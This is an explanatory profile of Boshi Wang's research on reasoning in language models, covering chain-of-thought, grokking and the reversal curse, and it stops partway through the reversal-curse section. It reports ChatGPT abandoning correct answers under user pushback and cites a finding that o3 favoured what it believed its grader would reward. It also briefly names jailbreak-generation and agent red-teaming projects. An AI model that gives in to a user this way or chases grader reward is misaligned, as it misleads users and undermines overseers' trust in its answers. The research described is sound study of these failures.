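# Boshi Wang: career and research on reasoning in language models

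## Who is Boshi Wang, and what has the career been so far?

Boshi Wang (汪博石) is a computer scientist who studies how language models reason and where their reasoning fails. Wang began a PhD at Ohio State University in August 2021 under Huan Sun. Wang's papers since then cover how models reason step by step, what they can infer from memorised facts, and how they use software tools. Most of this work concerns what a language model has learned when it gives a right answer. Wang's home page lists the current focus as understanding and improving the reasoning of large language models.

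A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. This lets the model answer questions, hold a conversation or issue commands to other software. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers and sends those lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from the lists for different fragments, then transforms the result using the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anything the model can recall without looking it up has to come from those weights, a store that researchers call parametric memory.

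When a model is asked in which city the composer of the Moonlight Sonata was born and answers "Bonn", its training text may have contained that exact question. Or the model may have stored two separate facts, that Beethoven wrote the sonata and that he came from Bonn, and combined them. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, but the difference matters because only a model that can combine facts can answer questions that link facts nobody has written down together.

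A model can combine facts in the text it writes or inside its network. In explicit reasoning, it writes out the intermediate steps, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to do this by including worked examples in the prompt or telling the model to think step by step. The primer *Reinforcement Learning for Agents* credits these two versions to 2022 papers by Wei and colleagues and by Kojima and colleagues. Newer models often write such steps without being prompted to. In implicit reasoning, the network's layers combine the facts and the model outputs "Bonn" directly.

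Wang has studied both the reasoning steps that language models write out and the implicit reasoning they do without writing any. Written steps are easy to read, but they may not be what produced the answer. Implicit reasoning leaves no text to read, so a researcher has to control the model's training data or examine the network's internals.

### Shanghai and the papers before language models

Wang studied computer science at ShanghaiTech University from September 2016 to July 2020 and spent the summer of 2019 in the Robotics Institute's Summer Scholars programme at Carnegie Mellon University. In the second half of 2020, Wang was a research assistant at ShanghaiTech's Institute of Mathematical Sciences. Wang was then a research intern at Microsoft Research Asia from January to June 2021 and started the PhD two months later.

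The three papers from this period are not about language. The most mathematical one is about recovering unknowns from shuffled measurements. For example, each thermometer in a set might measure a known mixture of a few unknown heat sources. If the readings arrive in order, the sources can be found by solving the linear equations $y = Ax$. If the readings have been shuffled, the problem becomes $y = \Pi A x$, where $\Pi$ is an unknown reordering, and it is no longer obvious that only one $x$ fits. Mathematicians call this problem unlabeled sensing. Homomorphic sensing generalizes it by allowing $\Pi$ to be any linear map from a given finite set. In *Homomorphic Sensing*, Peng, Wang and Tsakiris (2021) found tighter and simpler conditions under which the solution is unique. They also showed that the solution is locally stable when the readings contain noise, and that less demanding conditions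 suffice under a sparsity assumption, meaning that most of the unknowns are zero.

Wang next worked on job scheduling in cloud computing. Cloud companies sell some machine time in advance at a discount, with each customer specifying a number of processor cores, a duration, and the earliest and latest acceptable start. The company wants to fit as many of these jobs as possible into quiet hours, but it doesn't know how much capacity will be free because full-price customers can arrive at any time. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed a method in *Predictive Job Scheduling under Uncertain Constraints in Cloud Computing* that lets the operator choose how often the schedule may exceed the real capacity. The method forecasts a range of possible capacities for each hour. If the operator sets a tolerance of 5%, it plans for a capacity low enough that, according to the forecast, the real capacity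 has only a 5% chance of being lower. A fast greedy algorithm then places the jobs.

Imperfect forecasts can push the actual rate of overruns above the tolerance. During training, the method measures that excess, uses it to retune the forecasting model, and then schedules again. On three public datasets from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, it kept overruns under control and outperformed existing methods.

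The third paper, *Automatic Loss Function Search for Predict-Then-Optimize Problems with Strong Ranking Property*, addresses the problem that a more accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a better decision. Suppose two routes take 30 and 31 minutes. A forecast of 32 and 31 has a small squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, but sends the driver the slower way, while a forecast of 50 and 60 has a large error but picks the faster route. Training a model only to reduce squared error may therefore not improve its decisions. Wang, Yi and colleagues proposed a different training target, the total group preorder loss (a preorder is a ranking that allows ties), and a differentiable version of it that suits ordinary neural-network training. They tested the approach on ranking, finding shortest paths, and the knapsack problem of packing the most value into limited space, and reported significantly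 better results than other methods built for such problems.

The scheduling and loss-function papers almost certainly came out of the Microsoft internship. Microsoft Research lists both among its publications, and Hang Dong, Bo Qiao, Chuan Luo and Qingwei Lin are co-authors on both. The loss-function paper was not published until ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference, when Wang was already in Ohio. The sensing paper probably came out of the assistantship at ShanghaiTech, since its date fits and its three authors share a single affiliation.

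### Ohio State

Sun is an associate professor of computer science who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. An early entry in Ohio State University's *Faculty and Students in CLLT at OSU*, a list of the university's computational linguists, gives Wang's interests as question answering, reasoning over knowledge and pretrained language models. The last was the usual term for language models before chatbots made them famous.

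The group as a whole has moved towards agents, meaning language models that take actions in software. Its home page at Ohio State University lists work on building and testing language models and agents, alongside work on understanding and reducing their safety risks. The safety projects include AmpleGCG, which generates strings of text that bypass models' safety training, and RedTeamCUA, which tests computer-operating agents by exposing them to hostile content. Neither is among the ten publications listed for Wang in ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers. Wang has worked more on basic questions about what transformers can learn. Sun was also seeking postdoctoral researchers in that subject, according to the January 2026 version of the group's page.

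Some of the money for that basic research comes from funders with an interest in AI safety. Wang and Sun (2025) studied why models that learn a fact in one direction fail to recall it in the other. In that paper, *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, they thank Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), as well as the US National Science Foundation.

Yu Su runs the neighbouring group, which is closely linked to Sun's, and most of the photographs on Sun's page show both teams together. Su co-directs the university's natural language processing group, OSU NLP, and has co-written at least six papers with Wang. One, from 2023, is about predicting missing links in knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as connections between things. Su also co-wrote the 2024 paper on grokking, the late onset of generalisation after very long training, and papers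 on agents and tool use.

Two older students in Sun's group shaped the early part of Wang's PhD. Xiang Deng co-authored Wang's first language-model paper, a 2022 paper on training models to recall the facts for a multi-step question one at a time. Deng also co-authored the 2023 study of what makes chain-of-thought prompting work, and was first author of Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks for agents that use websites, on which Wang was sixth of eight authors. Xiang Yue worked with Wang on the grokking paper and on a 2023 test of whether ChatGPT would defend a correct answer in a debate. Yue also led a paper, with Wang as second author, on using language models to check whether a cited source supports a statement.

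Deng and Yue defended their dissertations in August 2023. According to Ohio State's list of the group's alumni, Deng went to Google and Yue to a postdoctoral position hosted by Carnegie Mellon. The grokking paper came out in 2024, so Yue and Wang evidently kept working together.

Wang has returned to Microsoft twice during the PhD. From June to August 2023, Wang was a research intern at Semantic Machines, a Microsoft conversational AI team where Su had been a researcher since 2018. The 2024 paper on teaching models to use tools probably came out of that internship. Wang wrote it with Su, Hao Fang, Jason Eisner and Benjamin Van Durme, and Su had already published with the last three in 2022.

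Wang's home page does not list the later internship, but there is good evidence for it in *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives a software agent access to a project's past changes to help it find the files responsible for a bug, and a footnote attributes Wang's work to an internship at Microsoft. The footnote gives no dates or team, but this cannot be the 2023 internship, because the method extends a system from 2025 and the experiments use a benchmark from the same year.

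Wang is first author of five of the seven papers on the home page's selected list, including the studies of chain-of-thought prompting, debate and grokking. By contrast, Wang is fifth of twenty authors on ScienceAgentBench, a large 2025 benchmark project that tests agents on scientific data analysis, so it is weak evidence of Wang's own views.

### Honours and latest documented position

The 2022 paper with Deng and Sun was selected for an oral presentation at EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing. In July 2023 the chain-of-thought study received an honourable mention in the best paper awards at ACL, the field's other leading conference. Mind2Web was a spotlight paper that year at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a distinction given to about the top 5%, according to Su's home page. NeurIPS named Wang one of its top reviewers in 2024. In 2025 Ohio State's computer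 science department gave Wang its Outstanding Graduate Research Award, which students of Sun's had also won in each of the four previous years.

Wang's present position is harder to establish. The home page describes Wang as a fourth-year PhD student, which dates the description to the 2024–25 academic year, since Wang started in August 2021. Its latest news is from October 2024. As of January 2026, the group's page did not list Wang among its PhD graduates, although it already included the 2025 award and undergraduates who had left in 2025. The February 2026 version of the reversal curse paper still lists Wang at Ohio State, with a university email address. An affiliation on a paper is weak evidence on its own, since authors usually name the place where they did the work, but this one agrees with the group's list of graduates.

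Wang's last documented position, as of February 2026, is PhD student at Ohio State University. There appears to be no public dissertation, defence notice or announcement of a new employer.

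## What did Wang find about step-by-step answers and defending them?

### Drawing out one fact at a time

Language models in the early 2020s often stored the facts that a question needed but couldn't put them together. In *Iteratively Prompt Pre-trained Language Models for Chain of Thought* (2022), Wang, Deng and Sun give the example of asking where the father of Gwilym Lloyd George was born. A model might have memorised that the father was David Lloyd George and where David Lloyd George was born, and still get the question wrong. They wanted a way to make the model recall the two facts in order.

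Retraining the whole model is expensive and can damage what it already knows. So they left the main model's weights alone and trained a smaller network, the prompter, to steer it. The prompter reads the question and any facts recalled so far, and computes a set of vectors that go in front of the main model's input. These act like extra words, except that they needn't match any real word. The main model writes out a fact, that fact joins the context, and the prompter computes new vectors for the next step. In symbols, the prompt at step $j$ is

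$$T_j = f_W(q, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

where $q$ is the question, $c_1$ to $c_{j-1}$ are the facts recalled so far, and $W$ stands for the prompter's trained weights. Two earlier methods, prompt tuning and prefix tuning, also train vectors to steer a frozen model, but they use the same vectors at every step.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods on three datasets. 2WikiMultiHopQA and R4C contain questions that link several facts about people, places and works. The third dataset is about categories. For example, a whale has a belly button because whales are mammals and mammals have belly buttons. The researchers first gave the main model extra training on the relevant facts, so that a wrong answer would point to failed recall rather than missing knowledge.

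On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the largest dataset, answers based on the prompter's recalled facts scored 47.9 out of 100 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Prompt tuning, applied step by step, scored 30.2, and prefix tuning scored 36.4. Retraining the main model step by step did slightly better than the prompter, at 50.9. The prompter's lead over prefix tuning was much smaller elsewhere, at one point on R4C and about the same on the category questions.

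A prompter could in principle score well by learning patterns in the dataset, without using the main model's knowledge. To check for this, Wang and his coauthors wiped the main model's weights and trained the prompter again. The retrained prompter recovered almost none of the facts.

The method needs training questions that come with the right facts in the right order. Chain-of-thought prompting, which appeared at about the same time, needs only a few worked examples. At the time, it worked well only in very large models, typically those with more than 100 billion parameters, and nobody knew quite why.

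### Worked examples with bad reasoning

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested the natural explanation, that the model learns how to reason from the examples, by filling the examples with nonsense. In one example problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, they eat 35, and the question is how many are left.

- **Valid:** add 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtract 35 to get 39.
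- **Invalid:** subtract 32 from 42 to get 10, add 35 to get 45, then subtract 6 to get 39. The 6 comes from nowhere.

They rewrote all eight arithmetic examples by hand in this way. They then gave 800 school-level word problems from the GSM8K benchmark to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They also tried examples with sound steps in scrambled order, and examples with steps from another problem.

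| Worked examples in the prompt | Correct answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Answer only, no reasoning | 15.4% |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5% |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5% |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| Steps about an unrelated problem | 11.0% |

When the examples in its prompt contained invalid reasoning, the model kept about four fifths of the accuracy it had with valid examples. It didn't copy the invalid reasoning, and when it reached the right answer, its own steps were almost always sound. The result was similar on a set of 125 factual questions, where F1 fell from 45.2 to 39.4.

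Like the valid examples, the invalid ones used the people and numbers in the question, and each step followed on from earlier ones. Breaking either property hurt the model's performance far more than breaking the logic. In one condition, the reasoning was unrelated to the question, so the chocolate problem came with a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's resulting solutions and found that 15 were also about something other than the question, with cats, dogs and bus passengers coming up repeatedly.

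They concluded that the model had already learned this kind of reasoning in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. The examples mostly showed it what an answer should look like, with steps that were in order and relevant to the question. Results from other models fit this. A newer version, text-davinci-003, lost only three points when the examples contained invalid reasoning. Even the unrelated examples made no difference to the accuracy of Google's Flan-PaLM, which had been trained directly on step-by-step solutions to such tasks.

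Text-davinci-002 scored nine points lower with invalid examples, so the validity of the reasoning had some effect. Seven of the eight invalid arithmetic examples also still ended in the right answer. The experiment changed only the examples in the prompt, so it doesn't show how much the model depends on the steps it writes itself. Wang and colleagues point out that both tasks were of a familiar kind, so the result doesn't show that models can't learn a new way of reasoning from examples. They suggest testing that on tasks where the model has less prior knowledge.

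They also saw a drawback in the result. Someone who wanted invalid reasoning and supplied eight examples of it would not have got any, because the model relied on what it had already learned instead of the prompt.

### Arguing with ChatGPT

If a model can produce good solutions by following familiar patterns, a correct solution is weak evidence that it understands the problem. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?*, Wang, Yue and Sun (2023) looked for stronger evidence by arguing against the model's correct answers. They reasoned that a model that understands why an answer is correct should be able to defend it against a bad argument.

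Wang and colleagues kept the correct answer from the simulated user to avoid the Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was actually watching the questioner, who grew visibly tense as the taps approached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse did much worse. A user who knows the answer can help a chatbot in a similar way, for example by objecting only when it is wrong. Withholding the answer also makes the test closer to ordinary use, since people usually ask a chatbot questions that they can't answer themselves.

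The procedure, which they ran in the spring of 2023, had four steps:

1. ChatGPT solves each problem step by step, and only the problems it gets right go forward. On GSM8K that left 464 of 600.
2. ChatGPT writes a wrong solution to each of these problems, usually after a false hint about the answer.
3. A second copy of ChatGPT plays the user and starts from the wrong solution. Both copies have the same instruction, to work out the correct answer together. After stating their solutions they argue for two rounds. Each problem gets two conversations, one with the model speaking first and one with the user speaking first.
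4. ChatGPT summarises each conversation. If the two sides agree on a wrong answer, it counts as a failure. If they agree on the right answer or don't agree at all, it counts as a success.

They also ran a smaller test of GPT-4, with ChatGPT still playing the user. The table gives failure rates for three of the benchmarks. Under "Either", a problem counts as failed if at least one of its two conversations failed.

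| Benchmark | ChatGPT, model first | ChatGPT, user first | ChatGPT, either | GPT-4, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 36.0% | 12.3% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| PrOntoQA (formal logic) | 37.8% | 63.2% | 79.2% | 19.0% |
| StrategyQA (common sense) | 19.5% | 4.2% | 22.8% | 8.7% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the "either" figures, but these give the model two chances to fail. On GSM8K, ChatGPT failed both conversations on only 6.7% of problems, and its average failure rate for a single conversation was 24.1%. For StrategyQA, Wang and colleagues counted conversations that ended in "it depends" as successes because many of those questions have no definite answer. Counting them as failures would raise the failure rate from 22.8% to 50.2%.

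ChatGPT may have accepted wrong solutions because it had low confidence in its original answers. To test this, Wang and his coauthors had it solve each problem nine more times, with some randomness in its wording. On the GSM8K problems where all nine solutions were correct, it still failed the debate 35.1% of the time. They also showed it the user's wrong solution on its own and asked whether it was correct. ChatGPT rejected 64% of these GSM8K solutions but failed the debate on 37.4% of those it rejected.

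Repeated sampling only measures a model's consistency, though. Another task, Navigate, asks whether a list of directions leads back to the starting point. ChatGPT got 58% of these yes-or-no questions right, not far above guessing. On the questions it got right, about 93% of its repeated answers were also right, as would happen if it simply favoured one answer. It failed the debate on 95.9% of those questions. This fits the authors' suspicion that some correct answers had little understanding behind them, but it also means that not every failure involved the model giving up something it knew.

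Wang and colleagues read 30 of the GSM8K failures and sorted them into three types:

- **Giving in at once (50%).** In one problem, ChatGPT correctly worked out that Greta had 48 brownies left. The user objected that Greta's 66 brownies came to 660 "individual brownies", so the answer was 480. ChatGPT apologised and agreed.
- **Arguing about the wrong thing (30%).** ChatGPT had found that Carly made 3 cupcakes, and the user thought it was 6. ChatGPT pointed out, rightly, that the user's figures gave 18 treats when the class needed only 10. It then concluded that Carly made 6.
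- **Misreading the user (20%).** The right number of televisions was 25 and the user had calculated 15. ChatGPT replied that the user had made a mistake, because the calculation gave 15 and not 25. It then settled on 15.

### Why did it give in?

Wang and colleagues think the problem comes from both the original model's weak understanding and the later training that turned it into a chatbot. Suppose a human trainer spots a mistake and writes the reply the model should have given, starting with an apology. If the model can't see the mistake, it can't learn to apologise because of it. It can only learn to apologise when a conversation looks a certain way, for example when the user objects. Training it to stand firm has the same problem, since it may learn to do so without knowing why its answer was right. Their main evidence is that ChatGPT's apologies read like a template. They had no access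 to the training data, and they say it is difficult to give a definite answer.

Later work on open models supports only part of this. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, after each stage of training in three model families. On opinions and personal advice, it rose sharply when the models learned to imitate example replies, which fits the apology explanation. But on maths and medical questions, models in all three families dropped correct answers most often before that stage and less often afterwards. The score before that stage is hard to interpret because a pretrained model isn't built for conversation. Still, for questions with a right answer, this pattern points more to weak understanding than to learned apologies.

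In 2022, Perez and colleagues found sycophancy mainly on subjects such as politics and philosophy, where it is debatable how much harm it does. In the debate paper, Wang and colleagues argue on safety grounds that giving in on a question with a definite answer is never desirable, because it can spread misinformation and reinforce the user's misunderstanding. They also cast doubt on reports that models improve when they get feedback. If people only object to wrong answers, the objection reveals that the answer is wrong, and the model can respond to that cue as Clever Hans did. A fair test would include invalid feedback to see whether the model rejects it.

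They recommend that developers stress-test a model before tuning it further, since accuracy alone can hide the problem, and train models to express uncertainty instead of guessing. They also advise against "brute-force behavior cloning", which trains a model to copy replies whether or not it understands them. They prefer reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts and so builds on what it can already do.

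Reinforcement learning may bring its own problems. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 increasingly sided with what it believed its automated grader would reward as this training went on. This differs from yielding to a user.

### What the debate test leaves out

The debate experiment used only one wrong solution per problem and one style of simulated user, who was polite and sometimes quick to concede. A more stubborn user or a cleverer wrong solution might have produced more failures. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) found that the style of challenge can matter a great deal. They tested eleven leading models, and the models' ranking when challenges asserted the opposite answer was almost unrelated to their ranking when challenges only expressed doubt.

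The user in the experiment is always wrong, so a model told never to back down would score perfectly. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason not to simply instruct the model to be more defensive. A useful model has to reject bad objections and accept good ones, but the experiment tests only whether it rejects bad ones.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both abilities in small open models, by telling them that their answer didn't seem right and asking if they were sure. Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model gets right at first, $k$ the share of right answers that it then abandons, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it then corrects. The challenge changes accuracy by

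$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak$$

so it helps whenever $a < c/(c+k)$. With room for a long reply, the model Qwen3-4B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. It had started at 66% accuracy, and the challenge raised that by 5.7 points. With replies cut off at 96 tokens (roughly 70 words), accuracy fell slightly instead. Lee also tried to stop the model from caving by adjusting its internal activity, in a version of the test that allowed no reasoning. Caving fell from 6.1% to zero, but corrections fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. That is more or less the never-yield model.

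*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, reports less encouraging evidence on corrections. Empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. The results may differ because a model can rework a calculation when challenged but can't recall a fact it never stored.

### Do current models still give in?

The closest recent counterpart to Wang's experiment is *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026). It also tested each model only on questions the model had answered correctly, but it presented a single model-written argument for a wrong option, with no simulated user or back-and-forth. The seven models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (the older and much smaller Llama-3.1-8B) of their correct answers. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%, or 30.4% when the prompt said that the argument was its own earlier work. All the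 models ran with extended reasoning switched off.

Reasoning seems to make models much less likely to give in to a user who pushes a wrong answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) had scripted users push a wrong answer for three turns against eight recent models. With reasoning off, the models gave in on 1.3% of easily checked facts but on 29.7% of hard logic puzzles. Most of the puzzle failures were on puzzles that the model couldn't solve, where models adopted the user's answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 3.5% on puzzles that they could solve reliably. With maximum reasoning, two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never adopted the user's wrong answer in about 1,200 conversations about puzzles and equations.

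The 3.5% is the closest match to Wang's 35.1% on problems that ChatGPT solved every time. The tests differ too much for the gap to measure progress exactly. The scripted users kept repeating their answer, usually with a fallacy or an emotional appeal, whereas Wang's simulated user criticised the model's working. Even so, the behaviour Wang found in 2023 now looks much less general. Without extended reasoning, some recent models still abandon many correct answers when given a plausible argument against them. But simple insistence no longer seems to change a model's answer when the model has the time and ability to check it.

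## Can a transformer reason without writing out the steps?

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) asked in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* whether a transformer can learn to reason implicitly, using only the knowledge stored in its weights. Implicit reasoning matters during pretraining because the model only predicts the next piece of existing text and can't write out steps to check an answer first. A model that can't combine facts internally also has to store every conclusion separately, so correcting one fact leaves the conclusions that depend on it unchanged.

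### Training long past memorisation

A model that can combine the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 should complete "Barack's wife was born in" with 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts that they controlled, to be sure that the answers they tested for weren't in the training data.

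That world had 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation. Each entity had 20 random relations to other entities, which made 40,000 "atomic" facts. From these the researchers derived two-step conclusions, or "inferred" facts, by the rule

$$\text{if } r_1(h) = b \text{ and } r_2(b) = t, \text{ then } r_2(r_1(h)) = t$$

where $h$ is the starting entity (Barack), $b$ the bridge (Michelle), $t$ the answer (1964), and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two relations, so that $r_1(h)$ is Barack's wife. An 8-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type had to predict the last item of each fact.

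The researchers reserved 5% of the atomic facts, which the model saw on their own but never as part of a two-step conclusion. The in-distribution test used new conclusions drawn from the other 95%, which the model had already seen in other combinations. The out-of-distribution test used conclusions built entirely from the reserved facts. A model that had learned the rule itself should pass both tests.

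After about 14,000 training steps, the model got over 99% of its training data right, but its accuracy on the in-distribution test had not exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy on that test approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This late generalisation is called grokking, and researchers had previously seen it mostly in small algorithmic tasks. Out-of-distribution accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Larger models grokked in fewer steps but likewise failed the out-of-distribution test.

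### Why the model needs two copies of a fact

Wang and colleagues then examined the model at many points in training. They used the logit lens, which shows the word an internal state most strongly predicts, and causal tracing, which tests whether a state affects the answer. For causal tracing, they ran the model on a question and on a slightly different question with a different answer. They then repeated the first run with one internal state copied in from the second, and checked whether the answer changed.

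In the grokked model, the lower layers look up Barack's wife and store Michelle at the position of the word "wife". The upper layers combine Michelle with "born in" and look up 1964. Before grokking, the logit lens could already detect Michelle at the same position, but swapping that state hardly affected the answer. The model had most likely memorised each conclusion instead of deriving it from the two facts. The second lookup formed during grokking.

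This explains the out-of-distribution failure. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the upper layers can't use a fact that only the lower layers store. They need a second copy of "Michelle was born in 1964". Training creates that copy only if the fact serves as the second step of a conclusion in the training data, and the reserved facts never do. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the model still found the right bridge entity for reserved facts and failed only at the second lookup.

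Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, list "the impossibility of OOD [out-of-distribution] generalization" among the assumptions they challenge, citing Wang's paper. The two papers disagree less than this suggests. In the newer study, the model eventually learned to answer questions in which only the first of the two facts was reserved, but never those in which only the second was. Wang's circuit predicts this, because the lower layers hold every fact. When both facts were reserved, as in Wang's tests, the model failed again. Wang's paper doesn't call the generalisation impossible either, since it reports a modified transformer that achieves it.

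Ye and colleagues consider even the first-step success "illusory". They think it occurred because the reserved facts' representations drifted into clusters that the other facts had already formed. The success also disappeared when at least half of the facts were reserved.

### Why more conclusions make grokking faster

Two copies of each fact still take less room than a long list of conclusions. Let $A$ be the number of atomic facts available for combination, and $\phi$ the number of inferred facts in training for each of them. A model that memorises everything stores

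$$N_{\text{mem}} = (1+\phi)A$$

facts, while one that reasons in two steps stores at most

$$N_{\text{gen}} = 2A.$$

In the main experiment $A$ was 38,000 and $\phi$ was 7.2, so memorising required storing about 312,000 facts and reasoning at most 76,000. The model memorises first because that is quicker to learn. But training also includes weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller and over time favours the solution that stores less. Raising $\phi$ widens the gap in storage and speeds up the switch to reasoning. With $\phi$ at 18, the model reached 96.7% on new conclusions before it had finished fitting the training data.

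Two further results fit the explanation. Stronger weight decay sped up grokking, and adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not change the relative delay. The second result counts against an earlier theory that grokking begins once the training set passes a critical size.

The switch may be less clear-cut than this account implies. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that models follow the same reasoning path on in-distribution questions before and after grokking, and that a model can grok without forming the generalising circuit. Those experiments used a transformer whose layers share weights, so they don't directly contradict Wang's measurements on a standard transformer.

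### Comparison and the large search task

Wang and colleagues also trained transformers to make comparisons, such as using two people's ages to determine who is older. Like composition, comparison requires two facts, and the model again learned it only through grokking, but this time it also succeeded on reserved facts. Neither age depends on the other, so the lower layers can look up both in parallel and leave the upper layers only to compare them. The model therefore needs just one copy of each fact, and it stores the reserved facts in the same place as the rest.

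The researchers built a harder version of the task to show what parametric memory can do. Suppose a model is trained on the facts that Ben is 40, Dan is 35, Ann is older than Ben, and Dan is older than Cal, but not on Ann's or Cal's age. These facts imply that Ann is older than Cal, but the model has to find Ben and Dan to work that out. In the experiment, each person in a question appeared in more than 50 facts on average, each useful go-between like Ben or Dan appeared in more than 900, and the wording gave no clue to the right ones.

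A small transformer trained on 563,000 such facts until it grokked scored 99.3%. It had inferred most of the missing ages, although its training didn't require this. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of early 2024, received in their prompts either all the facts about one attribute (28,200 on average) or a retrieved selection large enough to determine the answer (5,400).

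| Model | Facts supplied | Answer format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked transformer | In its weights | Direct | 99.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Retrieved | Direct | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved | Direct | 33.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Retrieved | Step by step | 31.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | Direct | 28.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Retrieved | Step by step | 12.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | All | Step by step | 11.3% |

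Random guessing would score 33.3%. Gemini did so badly with written steps mainly because its usual conclusion was that the question had no answer, which counted as wrong.

This test compares a model trained on one invented world with general models given that world's facts only in a prompt. It shows that a transformer can compress a large body of facts into a form that makes hard questions easy. It is weak evidence about today's commercial models, which are far better at long written reasoning and can also write a program to do the search.

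### Does sharing layers solve the problem?

If composition fails because the upper layers can't access facts stored in the lower layers, one remedy is to give both the same weights. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers identical to the first four, so the network in effect ran the same four layers twice. With a ratio of 12.6, the model began to answer out-of-distribution questions, though it learned these much more slowly than in-distribution ones.

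Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested the idea more thoroughly on a world of the same size. Sun is a co-author and the team thanks Wang for discussions, so this follow-up from the same group is not an independent check. A four-layer model failed completely on out-of-distribution questions when its layers ran once. It succeeded after about 7,000 passes through the data when they ran twice, and after about 2,000 when they ran four times. A standard eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed completely.

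Looping also helped with longer chains of facts. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 steps, and with extra loops at test time it could answer chains of up to 24. Too many loops made its predictions worse, a problem Kohli and colleagues call overthinking.

A standard transformer can also pass the test if its training data repeats each fact in the position used for the second step. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, showed the model every atomic fact a second time, with a placeholder in front to shift it to that position. In a smaller world of 200 entities, out-of-distribution accuracy rose from near zero to perfect. It didn't rise if only the reserved facts appeared in the new format, or if training included no two-step conclusions. They conclude that the gap isn't a fundamental limit of the architecture. Their result still supports Wang's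 diagnosis, because the added examples give the model the second-position practice that reserved facts normally lack. But every fact has to be repeated this way, which would be difficult with ordinary text.

Sharing layers isn't always enough, either. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looped transformers still compose facts imperfectly out of distribution, even when the bridge entity is available before the second loop starts. The form of the bridge entity may be the problem. The first loop produces Michelle as a predicted answer, but the second loop learned its facts from questions in which "Michelle" was an input word.

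Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, therefore designed looped models that convert the bridge entity back into an input word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. They trained these models on only a few two-step examples per atomic fact, compared with 12.6 in Wang's test. Under these conditions, an ordinary looped transformer never answered more than 1.2% of out-of-distribution questions correctly, but two of the three new designs answered almost all of them correctly.

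That success came from training the models only to predict the final answer, as Wang and Kohli had done. Real language models learn to predict every word. When Zhang and Chen trained that way, one of the two designs dropped to zero. The other peaked at 78% on average and then declined, finishing between 14% and 86% depending on the run. So it is unclear how much looping would help a language model trained on ordinary text.

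Writing down the bridge entity is still more reliable. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models trained to write out the intermediate step reach nearly 100% on the same kind of out-of-distribution question, while the looped transformer it also proposes does not.

### The reversal curse

Wang and Sun had proposed a similar mismatch in 2025 to explain a simpler failure, the reversal curse. A model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" usually can't complete "Mary Stone's husband is", even though its training data includes many examples of wives and husbands from which it should be able to learn the rule connecting the two.

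To find the cause of the failure, Wang and Sun trained transformers on invented facts with six pairs of opposite relations. The training data included every fact in both directions for one group of entities, so that the models could learn the rule. For a second group, it included each fact in only one direction, and Wang and Sun tested the models on the other.

In the first version, entities had no names. Each had its own embedding, so the model never had to work out from a string of words which entity it was dealing with. Wang and Sun scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank,

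$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

where $\text{rank}_i$ is the position of the correct answer in the model's ordered list of guesses for question $i$. A correct first guess earns 1, a correct second guess earns 0.5, and so on. Ordinary transformers scored between 0.81 and 0.975.

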